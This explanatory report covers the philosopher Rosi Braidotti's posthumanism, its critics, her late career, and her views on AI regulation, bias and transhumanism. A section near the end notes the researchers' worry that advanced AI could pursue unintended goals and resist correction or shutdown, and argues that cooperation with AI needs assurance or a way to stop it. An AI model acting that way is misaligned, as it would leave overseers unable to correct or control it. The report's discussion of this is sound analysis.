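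### From nomads to the posthuman

She was interested in the non-human before she took the new job. In 1996, while still professor of women's studies, she published a book in Italian on mothers, monsters and machines, and edited another with Nina Lykke on feminism, science and cyberspace. In *Metamorphoses* (2002) she extended her work on sexual difference to the differences between humans and animals, and between humans and machines. It came eight years after *Nomadic Subjects*, a delay she blames on institution-building. In *Transpositions* (2006) she added an ethics, contrasting *bios*, the life philosophers have traditionally reserved for humans, with *zoe*, the life that runs through all living things.

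Braidotti used the word "posthuman" in the title of a 2006 article, *Posthuman, All Too Human*, a title she reused for the Yale lectures. The article is about Donna Haraway, whom Braidotti reads as a Continental philosopher in a French tradition that begins from the body. Her book *The Posthuman* turned these interests into a general argument and brought her many more readers. Utrecht University's *Publications* lists translations of the book into German, Italian, Polish, Turkish, Spanish, Korean and Chinese by 2016.

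She followed it with two more books for Polity. *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019) deals with what scholars should study, and how, once they give up "Man" as the standard. In a lecture of the same name, announced in The Architect's Newspaper's *Rosi Braidotti, "Posthuman Knowledge"* (2019), she set out the book's starting point, which is that the present lies between a "Fourth Industrial Age" of advanced technology and a "Sixth Extinction" of species. In *Posthuman Feminism* (2022) she applied the theory to feminism, arguing for a politics that includes technology and the non-human world while still addressing gender, race and class. She had never really left feminism, since the first step in her case against "Man" comes directly from women's studies, and in her farewell lecture she denied that the phases of her work were separate.

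### The argument of *The Posthuman*

Braidotti calls her position critical posthumanism. She uses "posthuman" to describe a situation in which people can no longer take for granted what "human" means. She starts from the humanist ideal of "Man", which she illustrates with Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a well-proportioned man in a circle and a square. The ideal combined a perfect body with reason and moral self-control, and European thinkers treated it as universal. The figure is male, as Irigaray had said of the philosophers' supposedly neutral subject. He is also white, European, handsome and able-bodied. Few people resemble him, yet he served as a norm, and those who differed from him, such as women and colonised peoples, counted as inferior. In her view, "human" has always been a status that gives some people access to rights and protection, rather than a neutral name for a species.

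Anti-colonial writers made a similar charge. Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique, accused Europeans of betraying the humanist ideal, but wanted to rescue it from them. Braidotti writes that she is "none too fond of Humanism", yet she admits that freedom is her favourite humanist ideal, and she also values solidarity and emancipation. But she can't separate the good parts of humanism from the bad, since individualism breeds egotism and self-determination can turn into domination. This argument is weaker than her case against "Man", because an ideal may lead to abuses without being mistaken, and she still relies on several of these ideals herself. She is clearer in rejecting misanthropy. In 2007 an 18-year-old shot eight people dead at a Finnish school, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt with the words "Humanity is overrated". Braidotti rejects this as nihilistic misanthropy.

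She then questions anthropocentrism, the habit of ranking human beings above all other life. This doesn't follow from the criticism of "Man", because a feminist can want every human being to count equally and still rank them all above other animals. Braidotti accepted at Yale that the two criticisms have separate histories. She joins them using Spinoza's view that all matter is one, and adds the claim from modern biology that living matter organises itself. She concludes that nature and culture form a continuum, so human beings have no separate position from which to rule the rest.

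She calls the resulting ethic "zoe-centred egalitarianism". It does not extend human rights to every organism, because she thinks that would make humans the standard again. But she offers little guidance on what equality would require when, say, a farmer's interests conflict with a locust's.

Capitalism complicates the argument because, in Braidotti's view, companies seeking profit have already stopped treating humans as special. They make money from seeds, cells, animals and bacteria, and from genetic and behavioural data about people. Facebook is her everyday example. Investors value all of these as sources of information, so the differences between species matter less and less to them. Yet this does not make anyone equal. Braidotti cites 2003 figures that put the European Union's subsidy at $803 per cow, when national income per person in Ethiopia was $120. This is probably the most useful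 part of the book, because it shows that blurring the line between humans and other species is not good in itself, since biotechnology companies also do it for profit.

Braidotti describes a meeting at the Dutch academy of sciences where a cognitive scientist attacked the humanities for being centred on humans and for thinking within national borders, and concluded that the field should get no public money. Braidotti agrees with much of this criticism, but concludes that humanities scholars should study people together with the animals, machines and environments they depend on, and should work with scientists as equals. She told Heather Davis that these scholars also need their own fundamental research, as laboratories have, to develop concepts with no immediate use. She was less sure who would pay for it. She thought the private sector had everything to gain, but expected most companies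 not to listen.

### The Yale lectures and the new humanities

She gave her mature statement of these ideas in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Yale on 1 and 2 March 2017. Utrecht University's *Rosi Braidotti gives 2017 Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Yale University* (2017) lists a discussion the next day with Joanna Radin, a historian of medicine, and Rüdiger Campe, a scholar of German and comparative literature. Genevieve Lloyd, who had taught her in Canberra, advised her on drafts of the lectures.

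Braidotti now defines the posthuman more tightly than in the book, as the point where the criticism of "Man" converges with the criticism of human supremacy. She calls it "our historical condition, and not some future dystopia", so she is describing the present, unlike transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings by technology. She says the present contains both what people are ceasing to be and the beginnings of what they are becoming, so criticism that only denounces existing conditions is incomplete. It also needs affirmative ethics, the work of turning pain and criticism into a greater shared capacity to act. When Heather Davis raised the subject, Braidotti replied that it had nothing to do with optimism: "Who cares about how you feel?" This ethics can start from the experience of injustice, for example, because people who have suffered an injustice often understand how it works and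 can use that knowledge to form alliances.

The second lecture is about the posthumanities, her name for humanities research that is no longer only about humans. She traces them to the interdisciplinary "studies" that have grown up since the 1970s. Scholars in gender, race and postcolonial studies questioned who counted as human. Later fields, such as animal studies and critical plant studies, dealt more directly with the place of humans among other living things. She notes that her French teachers had little enthusiasm for these fields, even those their own work had inspired. They preferred a classical education, "the better to critique it".

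Her account of the environmental humanities makes it easiest to see what she has in mind. Scholars in this field study how history, literature and culture shape people's understanding of climate change. Those who focus on the sea sometimes speak of the "blue humanities". The field covers the whole planet and combines theory with data, ethnographic observation and artistic experiment. Braidotti thinks these scholars have a distinctive job, because nobody sees an abstraction like the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity has altered the entire Earth. Most people know it through images and stories, which humanities scholars are trained to interpret.

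This is not yet enough to make the field "posthuman" in her critical sense. For that, she imagines anti-nuclear campaigners, eco-feminists and other environmental activists first joining forces with people who study novels, films and games. Together they would then deal with companies and with the officials who write sustainability policy. The example shows that by research across disciplines she means more than adding a writer to a scientific conference. But she says who should meet and in what spirit, and much less about what they should try to find out.

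She also complains that universities are selective about which new humanities they support. Many now have programmes in the environmental, digital or medical humanities, and she acknowledges that corporate interests and public policy back the first two. At Yale she asked where the feminist, queer, migrant, decolonial, disabled and even "trailer park" humanities were. She argues that the new fields owe many of their ideas to feminist and postcolonial thought, which has few programmes of its own with "humanities" in their names.

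In the interview with Regan she makes a sharper charge against specialists on Deleuze, whose bibliographies, she says, leave out feminist, postcolonial and anti-racist work. She calls this "censorship and epistemic violence". Counting references would test the claim, but she gives no figures. Her own remedy has been to edit reference books. For the *Edinburgh Companion*, she wrote a chapter on the medical humanities with D. F. Oostveen and another alone on "feminist posthumanities".

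### Who are "we"?

The most serious objection comes from writers on race and colonialism. If many people have never been treated as fully human, it seems strange to announce now that the human is over. Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, an American literary scholar, asked in a 2015 essay on posthumanist theory in general whose conception of humanity its supporters proposed to move beyond. Braidotti reports a similar worry in *The Posthuman*, saying that race theorists share the reluctance she had described among women in *Patterns of Dissonance*. She discusses Gilroy, who blames Europeans for betraying the Enlightenment in their colonies and under fascism but still defends its ideals. Edward Said, the Palestinian-American critic, likewise thought it possible to criticise humanism in the name of humanism.

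Braidotti replies that "we are in this together but we are not one and the same". She argues that climate change and new technology affect everybody, so there is a "we", but they affect people very unequally, so nobody should speak as if "we" were already united. She has used versions of the phrase for years, including as the title of a 2020 article in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*. Her reply does answer the charge that she overlooks people who have been treated as less than human. *The Posthuman* opens with them, and at Yale she spoke of Olympe de Gouges, who demanded the rights of man for women and was guillotined, and of Toussaint Louverture, who demanded those rights for the slaves of Saint-Domingue.

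But both examples also help her critics, because De Gouges and Louverture wanted the universal principle applied to everyone, not discarded. Braidotti could answer that the principle failed them, but people who still lack basic protections have good reason to ask for human rights first, since courts and governments at least recognise the term. She hasn't shown that a posthuman politics would serve these people better.

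For other objections, this report relies mainly on Braidotti's own account. She told Heather Davis that Marxists accuse her side of having no politics, and that followers of Kant accuse it of hating humanity at a time of great suffering. She answers the Marxists that critics of capitalism are themselves part of it, and she later made a similar point to Lykke about the university. This is a fair point about the critics' position, but it leaves open what they should do. She told Regan that when people say Deleuze has no politics, she asks whether they need to be "spoon-fed a politics".

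Her answer to the Kantians is more developed. She respects philosophers such as Judith Butler, who base ethics on the vulnerability that people share, but thinks this approach keeps them focused on mourning. She would rather ask what people can do with the harm they have suffered. She also sees a risk that those who base their politics on that harm will end up competing over who has suffered most.

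It is harder to say whether the theory can guide research. Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, finds that it "raises various theoretical and empirical questions", though he also considers it a powerful framework for understanding contemporary societies. One problem is that Braidotti uses familiar words in unusually broad senses. At Yale she said that thinking takes place everywhere, not only in humans, but by "thinking" she meant roughly the capacity to affect things and be affected by them. The claim is true almost by definition in that sense, so a biologist would learn nothing new about plants from it.

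Another problem is how to judge posthuman scholarship. In *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities* (2018), Braidotti asks what would make a posthuman scholar scientifically credible, and proposes Spinoza's single substance as the foundation. A view about what exists doesn't by itself help anyone choose between two readings of a novel or two explanations of a flood. Her method of "cartography" is more practical. Scholars use the politics of location to map the power relations in a situation, and they can do this without accepting that all matter is one.

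## What is her position today, and what does she say about AI?

Braidotti formally retired from Utrecht in 2022. She is now Distinguished University Professor Emerita there, a title rather than a post, and an honorary professor at the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology (RMIT). Some web pages are out of date. Her Utrecht staff profile still lists her last chair at the bottom, and her Academia Europaea biography lists her as one of ten serving Distinguished University Professors.

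### The farewell lecture

Braidotti gave her valedictory lecture, "We are rooted but we flow", on 13 June 2022, from the same lectern as her inaugural lecture in May 1990. She asked whether she had achieved her aims from 1990, and answered, "Not all of them perhaps". She and her colleagues had wanted more women of every background in the university, more LGBTQ+ people and more study of popular culture. There were many women professors in the hall, but few women of colour, migrants or refugees, and she expected the work to take generations. She said that outsiders would be free once they could be "as mediocre as the average dominant subjects" and do just as well.

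The lecture's title sums up her theory of the nomadic subject, but she said that "we do not all flow with the same ease," since money and data cross borders more freely than migrants do. She conceded more to Benhabib's point about passports here than in her earlier replies. She also agreed with those who find "posthuman" an awful term.

Her advice to younger scholars was "don't drop out, drop in!" Four years earlier she had told Lykke that she would hesitate to apply for a university job if she were thirty. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though she was unlikely to tell students to leave while publicly thanking their university. She hoped she had been a "good ancestor" to them, a phrase she now uses for much of what she does in retirement. As the audience left, a colleague rang the university bell named after Anna Maria van Schurman. Braidotti has rung bells in Utrecht for decades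 as a member of the city's guild.

### Honours and visiting posts

Rosi Braidotti's website gives these as her main honours:

- 2005: Knight in the Order of the Netherlands Lion, from Queen Beatrix
- 2007: honorary degree, University of Helsinki
- 2009: Honorary Fellow, Australian Academy of the Humanities
- 2013: honorary degree, Linköping University
- 2014: Member, Academia Europaea
- 2022: Humboldt Research Award, from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, for her life's work

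Besides the year at Birkbeck, she was a fellow of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1994–95, held a visiting chair at the European University Institute in Florence from 2001 to 2003, and was a visiting professor at Cambridge in 2019. She also had an honorary post at University College London from 2021 to 2024 and a research fellowship at Bologna in 2022.

### Work since 2022

Her website lists her as a fellow of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank with bases in the United States and Venice, from 2024 to 2026. The institute lists her for 2024–2025, so she may have stayed another year. She contributed to its Future Humans project, which is about what life will become. She also advises the Nieuwe Instituut (New Institute) in Rotterdam, a museum and centre for architecture, design and digital culture, where she designs programmes and teaches a short course every year.

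She reaches far more people through *Otto e mezzo*, an Italian talk show on which she regularly discusses politics, feminism and her own concepts. According to her website, its audience is over 1.5 million. She also wrote a history of her family in Italian, *Il ricordo di un sogno* ("The Memory of a Dream", 2024). Her newest book, *Post-Nationalism, the Unfinished Project of the European Union* (2026), returns to her hope for a European citizenship that doesn't depend on national identity, which she described to LaFountain in 2008.

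Braidotti and her partner, Anneke Smelik, started the ROSANNA Fund in 2017 to support women at Utrecht at various stages of an academic career. In *Radicalism, legacy, and the future of the Humanities*, a January 2025 interview for Academia Europaea, she explained that the two of them had done well out of the university and had no children, so she regards the fund as a matter of justice between generations. Her summer school helps pay for the fund. The school used to take more than a hundred people, but in 2024 she cut it to thirty who specifically wanted to work with her.

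She is also placing her manuscripts with Atria in Amsterdam and her books with the Italian Women's Library in Bologna. In January 2026, a conference in Paris, "Rhizome Rosi", was devoted to her thought.

### What she thinks AI threatens

Braidotti's fullest statement of her views on AI is *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), a five-page essay in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*. She begins it by professing "technophilia". In the 1990s she was a cyberfeminist, one of the feminists who saw the internet as a tool for women's liberation, and she still thinks digital technology can free people. An Italian newspaper interview with her in June 2024 had the headline "Technology will free us".

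Her main fear is for democracy. A few companies own the platforms on which people live much of their lives, profit by recording what people do there, and face no effective checks. She wrote the essay soon after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and his alliance with Elon Musk and other technology owners made the matter more urgent for her. She mentions "techno-feudalism", the idea that such owners are becoming lords on whom everybody else depends.

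She also fears that AI, which she describes as "computational statistics to the nth power", will harden existing inequalities. A statistical system learns the most common patterns in its data, so it may treat people who differ from the majority as errors or noise. This can do serious harm when officials use such a system to decide who looks suspicious at a border, or when an army uses one to choose drone targets. Her point is strongest for face recognition, where researchers can measure error rates for each group. She goes further than this evidence when she writes that AI programmes "attempt to eradicate" difference, because a biased result doesn't show that anybody intended it.

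Braidotti's third worry is about the word "humanity". Companies promise that AI will improve human beings, as if everyone would benefit equally. Writing here as a lesbian and a feminist, she asks who will be improved, by what procedure and for what purpose. She is applying her earlier argument about "Man" to AI, because people who never counted as fully human may again be left out of a promise made to everyone.

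She says less about the environment in the essay, although she criticises others for ignoring it. She was more specific in the Academia Europaea interview, where she asked for studies of the ecological footprint of digital technologies and questioned whether people need all this computing. Her example, however, was cryptocurrency, which she said uses as much electricity as countries such as Iceland or Argentina.

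She holds the owners and chief executives of the technology companies responsible, along with their allies among right-wing politicians. She says their motives include anxiety about women's power and "ethnic replacement". She offers no evidence for this in the essay, but her case against concentrated ownership doesn't depend on it. In *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand at the Edge of the Sea* (2026), the philosopher Jan Rehmann accuses posthumanism of absolving humans of responsibility by erasing what is specific to them. The charge fits this essay poorly, whether or not it holds against other posthumanists, because Braidotti blames particular people rather than the machines.

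### What regulation she wants

Braidotti wants AI to develop with "participation, inclusion, consultation, and regulation". Her one concrete model is European. She writes that governments could regulate AI "along the lines proposed by the European Commission", and she told Academia Europaea that the European Union had already led the way on privacy and AI.

The Commission's proposal had already become law in 2024, as the AI Act. It bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for those it classes as high-risk, including some in border control. This covers part of what worries her. But the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not restrict automated weapons. It also doesn't break up monopolies, which falls under competition law. She does not discuss these gaps or say which further rules she would add.

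Braidotti calls for regulation, but she puts at least as much hope in building alternatives, such as open-access systems, decentralised networks and community-run projects. Since the 1990s artists, hackers and activists have tried to turn technology against the companies that dominate it, and she wants them to do the same with AI. Such alternatives would be harder to regulate. A regulator can fine a large company or inspect its records much more easily than it can a loose network of volunteers, so someone who wants both regulation and alternatives needs to say which rules would apply to the volunteers.

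### How affirmative ethics comes in

Braidotti expects her affirmative ethics to guide these choices. In an interview with Harvard's Graduate School of Design, she described the ethical life as the pursuit of relations and values that "enhance our power to act in the world", and called this ethics "a detoxing exercise in processing pain".

Braidotti describes the procedure most clearly in *Intelligence, Affirmative Ethics and the Anti-Fascist Life* (2025). People first acknowledge reactive emotions such as pain, anger, greed and fear. Then they try to understand where these emotions come from, which takes both feeling and critical intelligence. Finally, they use that understanding to change their relations with others, so that everyone involved can do more. She insists that this work is collective and that those who do it remain accountable.

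The article is about power, not AI, despite the first word of its title, and its abstract does not mention AI. It grew out of a conference on Deleuze and Guattari in Delft in July 2024. The "anti-fascist life" alludes to Foucault's preface to *Anti-Oedipus*, which describes the book as an introduction to living without fascism and warns readers not to fall in love with power. Fascism in this sense includes the "micro-fascisms" of everyday life, the small ways people come to enjoy domination or submit to it. The European University Institute's *How to live the anti-fascist life* (2023), published for a lecture in Florence that year, described fascism as a "cult of negativity" that uses despair to destroy shared hopes.

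Suppose an AI border system keeps flagging travellers from one ethnic group. The procedure might start with their anger, which leads them to ask who chose the data, who sold the system and which law allowed its use. They then join with lawyers and programmers to change or replace the system. Braidotti does not give this example, but it seems a fair reading of her hope that marginalised groups can reclaim AI "as a tool for their own empowerment".

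This is sensible as a guide to political organising, but less useful to a regulator, who has to decide whether a system is acceptable when it helps some people and harms others. "Does it increase our power to act?" is a good question, but the answer depends on whom "our" includes. In March 2025 she gave a talk on the policy implications of affirmative ethics at a workshop in Switzerland organised by GESDA, a Geneva foundation concerned with science and diplomacy, so she evidently thinks this work is unfinished.

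### Posthumanism and transhumanism

Braidotti's position differs from transhumanism, the programme of enhancing or surpassing human abilities by technology, though readers often confuse the two. She writes that she is "all in favour of posthuman transformation", and she agrees with transhumanists that the line between people and their devices has blurred. But she disagrees with them about what a human being is and who should control the change.

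In a 2018 interview with the Spanish magazine Telos, Braidotti called transhumanism an opportunistic philosophy that brings back Descartes's division of mind from body. She said its supporters treat intelligence as happening only in the brain, and so think a technological interface can upgrade it. To a follower of Spinoza like her, this is a basic mistake. Transhumanists also see themselves as completing the Enlightenment, but Braidotti thinks the Enlightenment's universal "human" never represented everyone.

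Her other objections are political. In the 2025 essay she accuses transhumanists of focusing on a distant future, including settlements on Mars, while neglecting the damage to the Earth now and ignoring the social and economic effects of technology. That is too sweeping, since the sociologist James Hughes, for one, has long argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments would make enhancements safe and available to everyone. Her criticism applies better to the billionaires she has in mind. She discussed Musk and the investor Peter Thiel on a recent podcast, Extrapolate with Rob Hof. According to the programme notes, she regards their transhumanism as an attempt to replace democracy with a hierarchical society.

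### Does she address loss of control?

In the essay on AI, Braidotti writes of "existential threats", by which she means the unchecked business model of the platforms and the ambitions of their owners. She does not discuss the worry of many AI researchers that advanced systems could pursue goals their makers never intended, and that people might be unable to correct them or shut them down.

She has come closest to discussing AI in the Telos interview. Asked whether technology was making humans lose control of their existence, she replied that she was not sure control should be their main aim, and suggested cooperation and coexistence instead. She also rejected apocalyptic ideas about the end of the species. She said people had always adapted to new machines, and she saw no reason why their relations with computers should differ from those with vacuum cleaners or dishwashers.

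The question was about technology in general, so it would be unfair to read her answer as a considered view of today's AI. She has since moved some way from the comparison with household appliances, writing in 2025 that AI is "far more complicated to deal with than previous technologies". Her reason is that it pervades human life, not that it might act against human wishes. But cooperation doesn't remove the problem of control, because people can cooperate safely with a powerful partner only if they have some assurance about what it will do or some way to stop it.

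She may also distrust the subject because of how people talk about it. In the essay she objects to a humanity "united by and in fear of" AI, and says that a general appeal to defend humanity "does not cut it for me". According to the podcast's notes, she calls the "doomsday" narrative fake, but they don't make clear whether she means AI, the climate or both. Her suspicion has some basis, because an appeal to humanity's survival can draw attention away from people already suffering harm. But a danger can threaten everybody and still hurt some people first, which is consistent with her own formula that "we" are in this together but are not one and the same.

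### Could her theory help the companies?

In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan objects that Braidotti's ideas could help the firms she attacks. In *Posthuman Knowledge* she welcomed moves to give legal standing to non-humans, with examples from nature. Carrigan points out that if a robot had legal standing, its owner might use that to deflect a lawsuit over the jobs it replaced. If the "data double" that a platform builds from someone's behaviour had its own standing, that person might lose their claim to the data. Corporations have been legal persons for centuries, and the results have rarely been what Braidotti would want.

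Carrigan connects this with a US court case in which Character.AI, a chatbot company, argued that free-speech law could protect its chatbots' output. The connection is loose, because a court could protect the output for the sake of the users who read it, without treating the chatbot as a person. Carrigan says posthumanists are not to blame for such claims but helped create a climate in which the claims seem plausible. Even so, someone who wants standing for a river but not for a chatbot has to explain the difference.

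Braidotti does not seem to have replied. In her essay on AI, she asks for stricter control of companies and never proposes rights for AI systems, so she clearly doesn't want the result that Carrigan fears. Her concept of *zoe* could also supply the missing distinction, since a river is full of living things and a chatbot is not alive. But she weakens that answer by listing algorithms alongside bacteria, animals and plants as non-humans with which people are entangled, and by asking readers to reimagine AI as "an agent of radical relationality".
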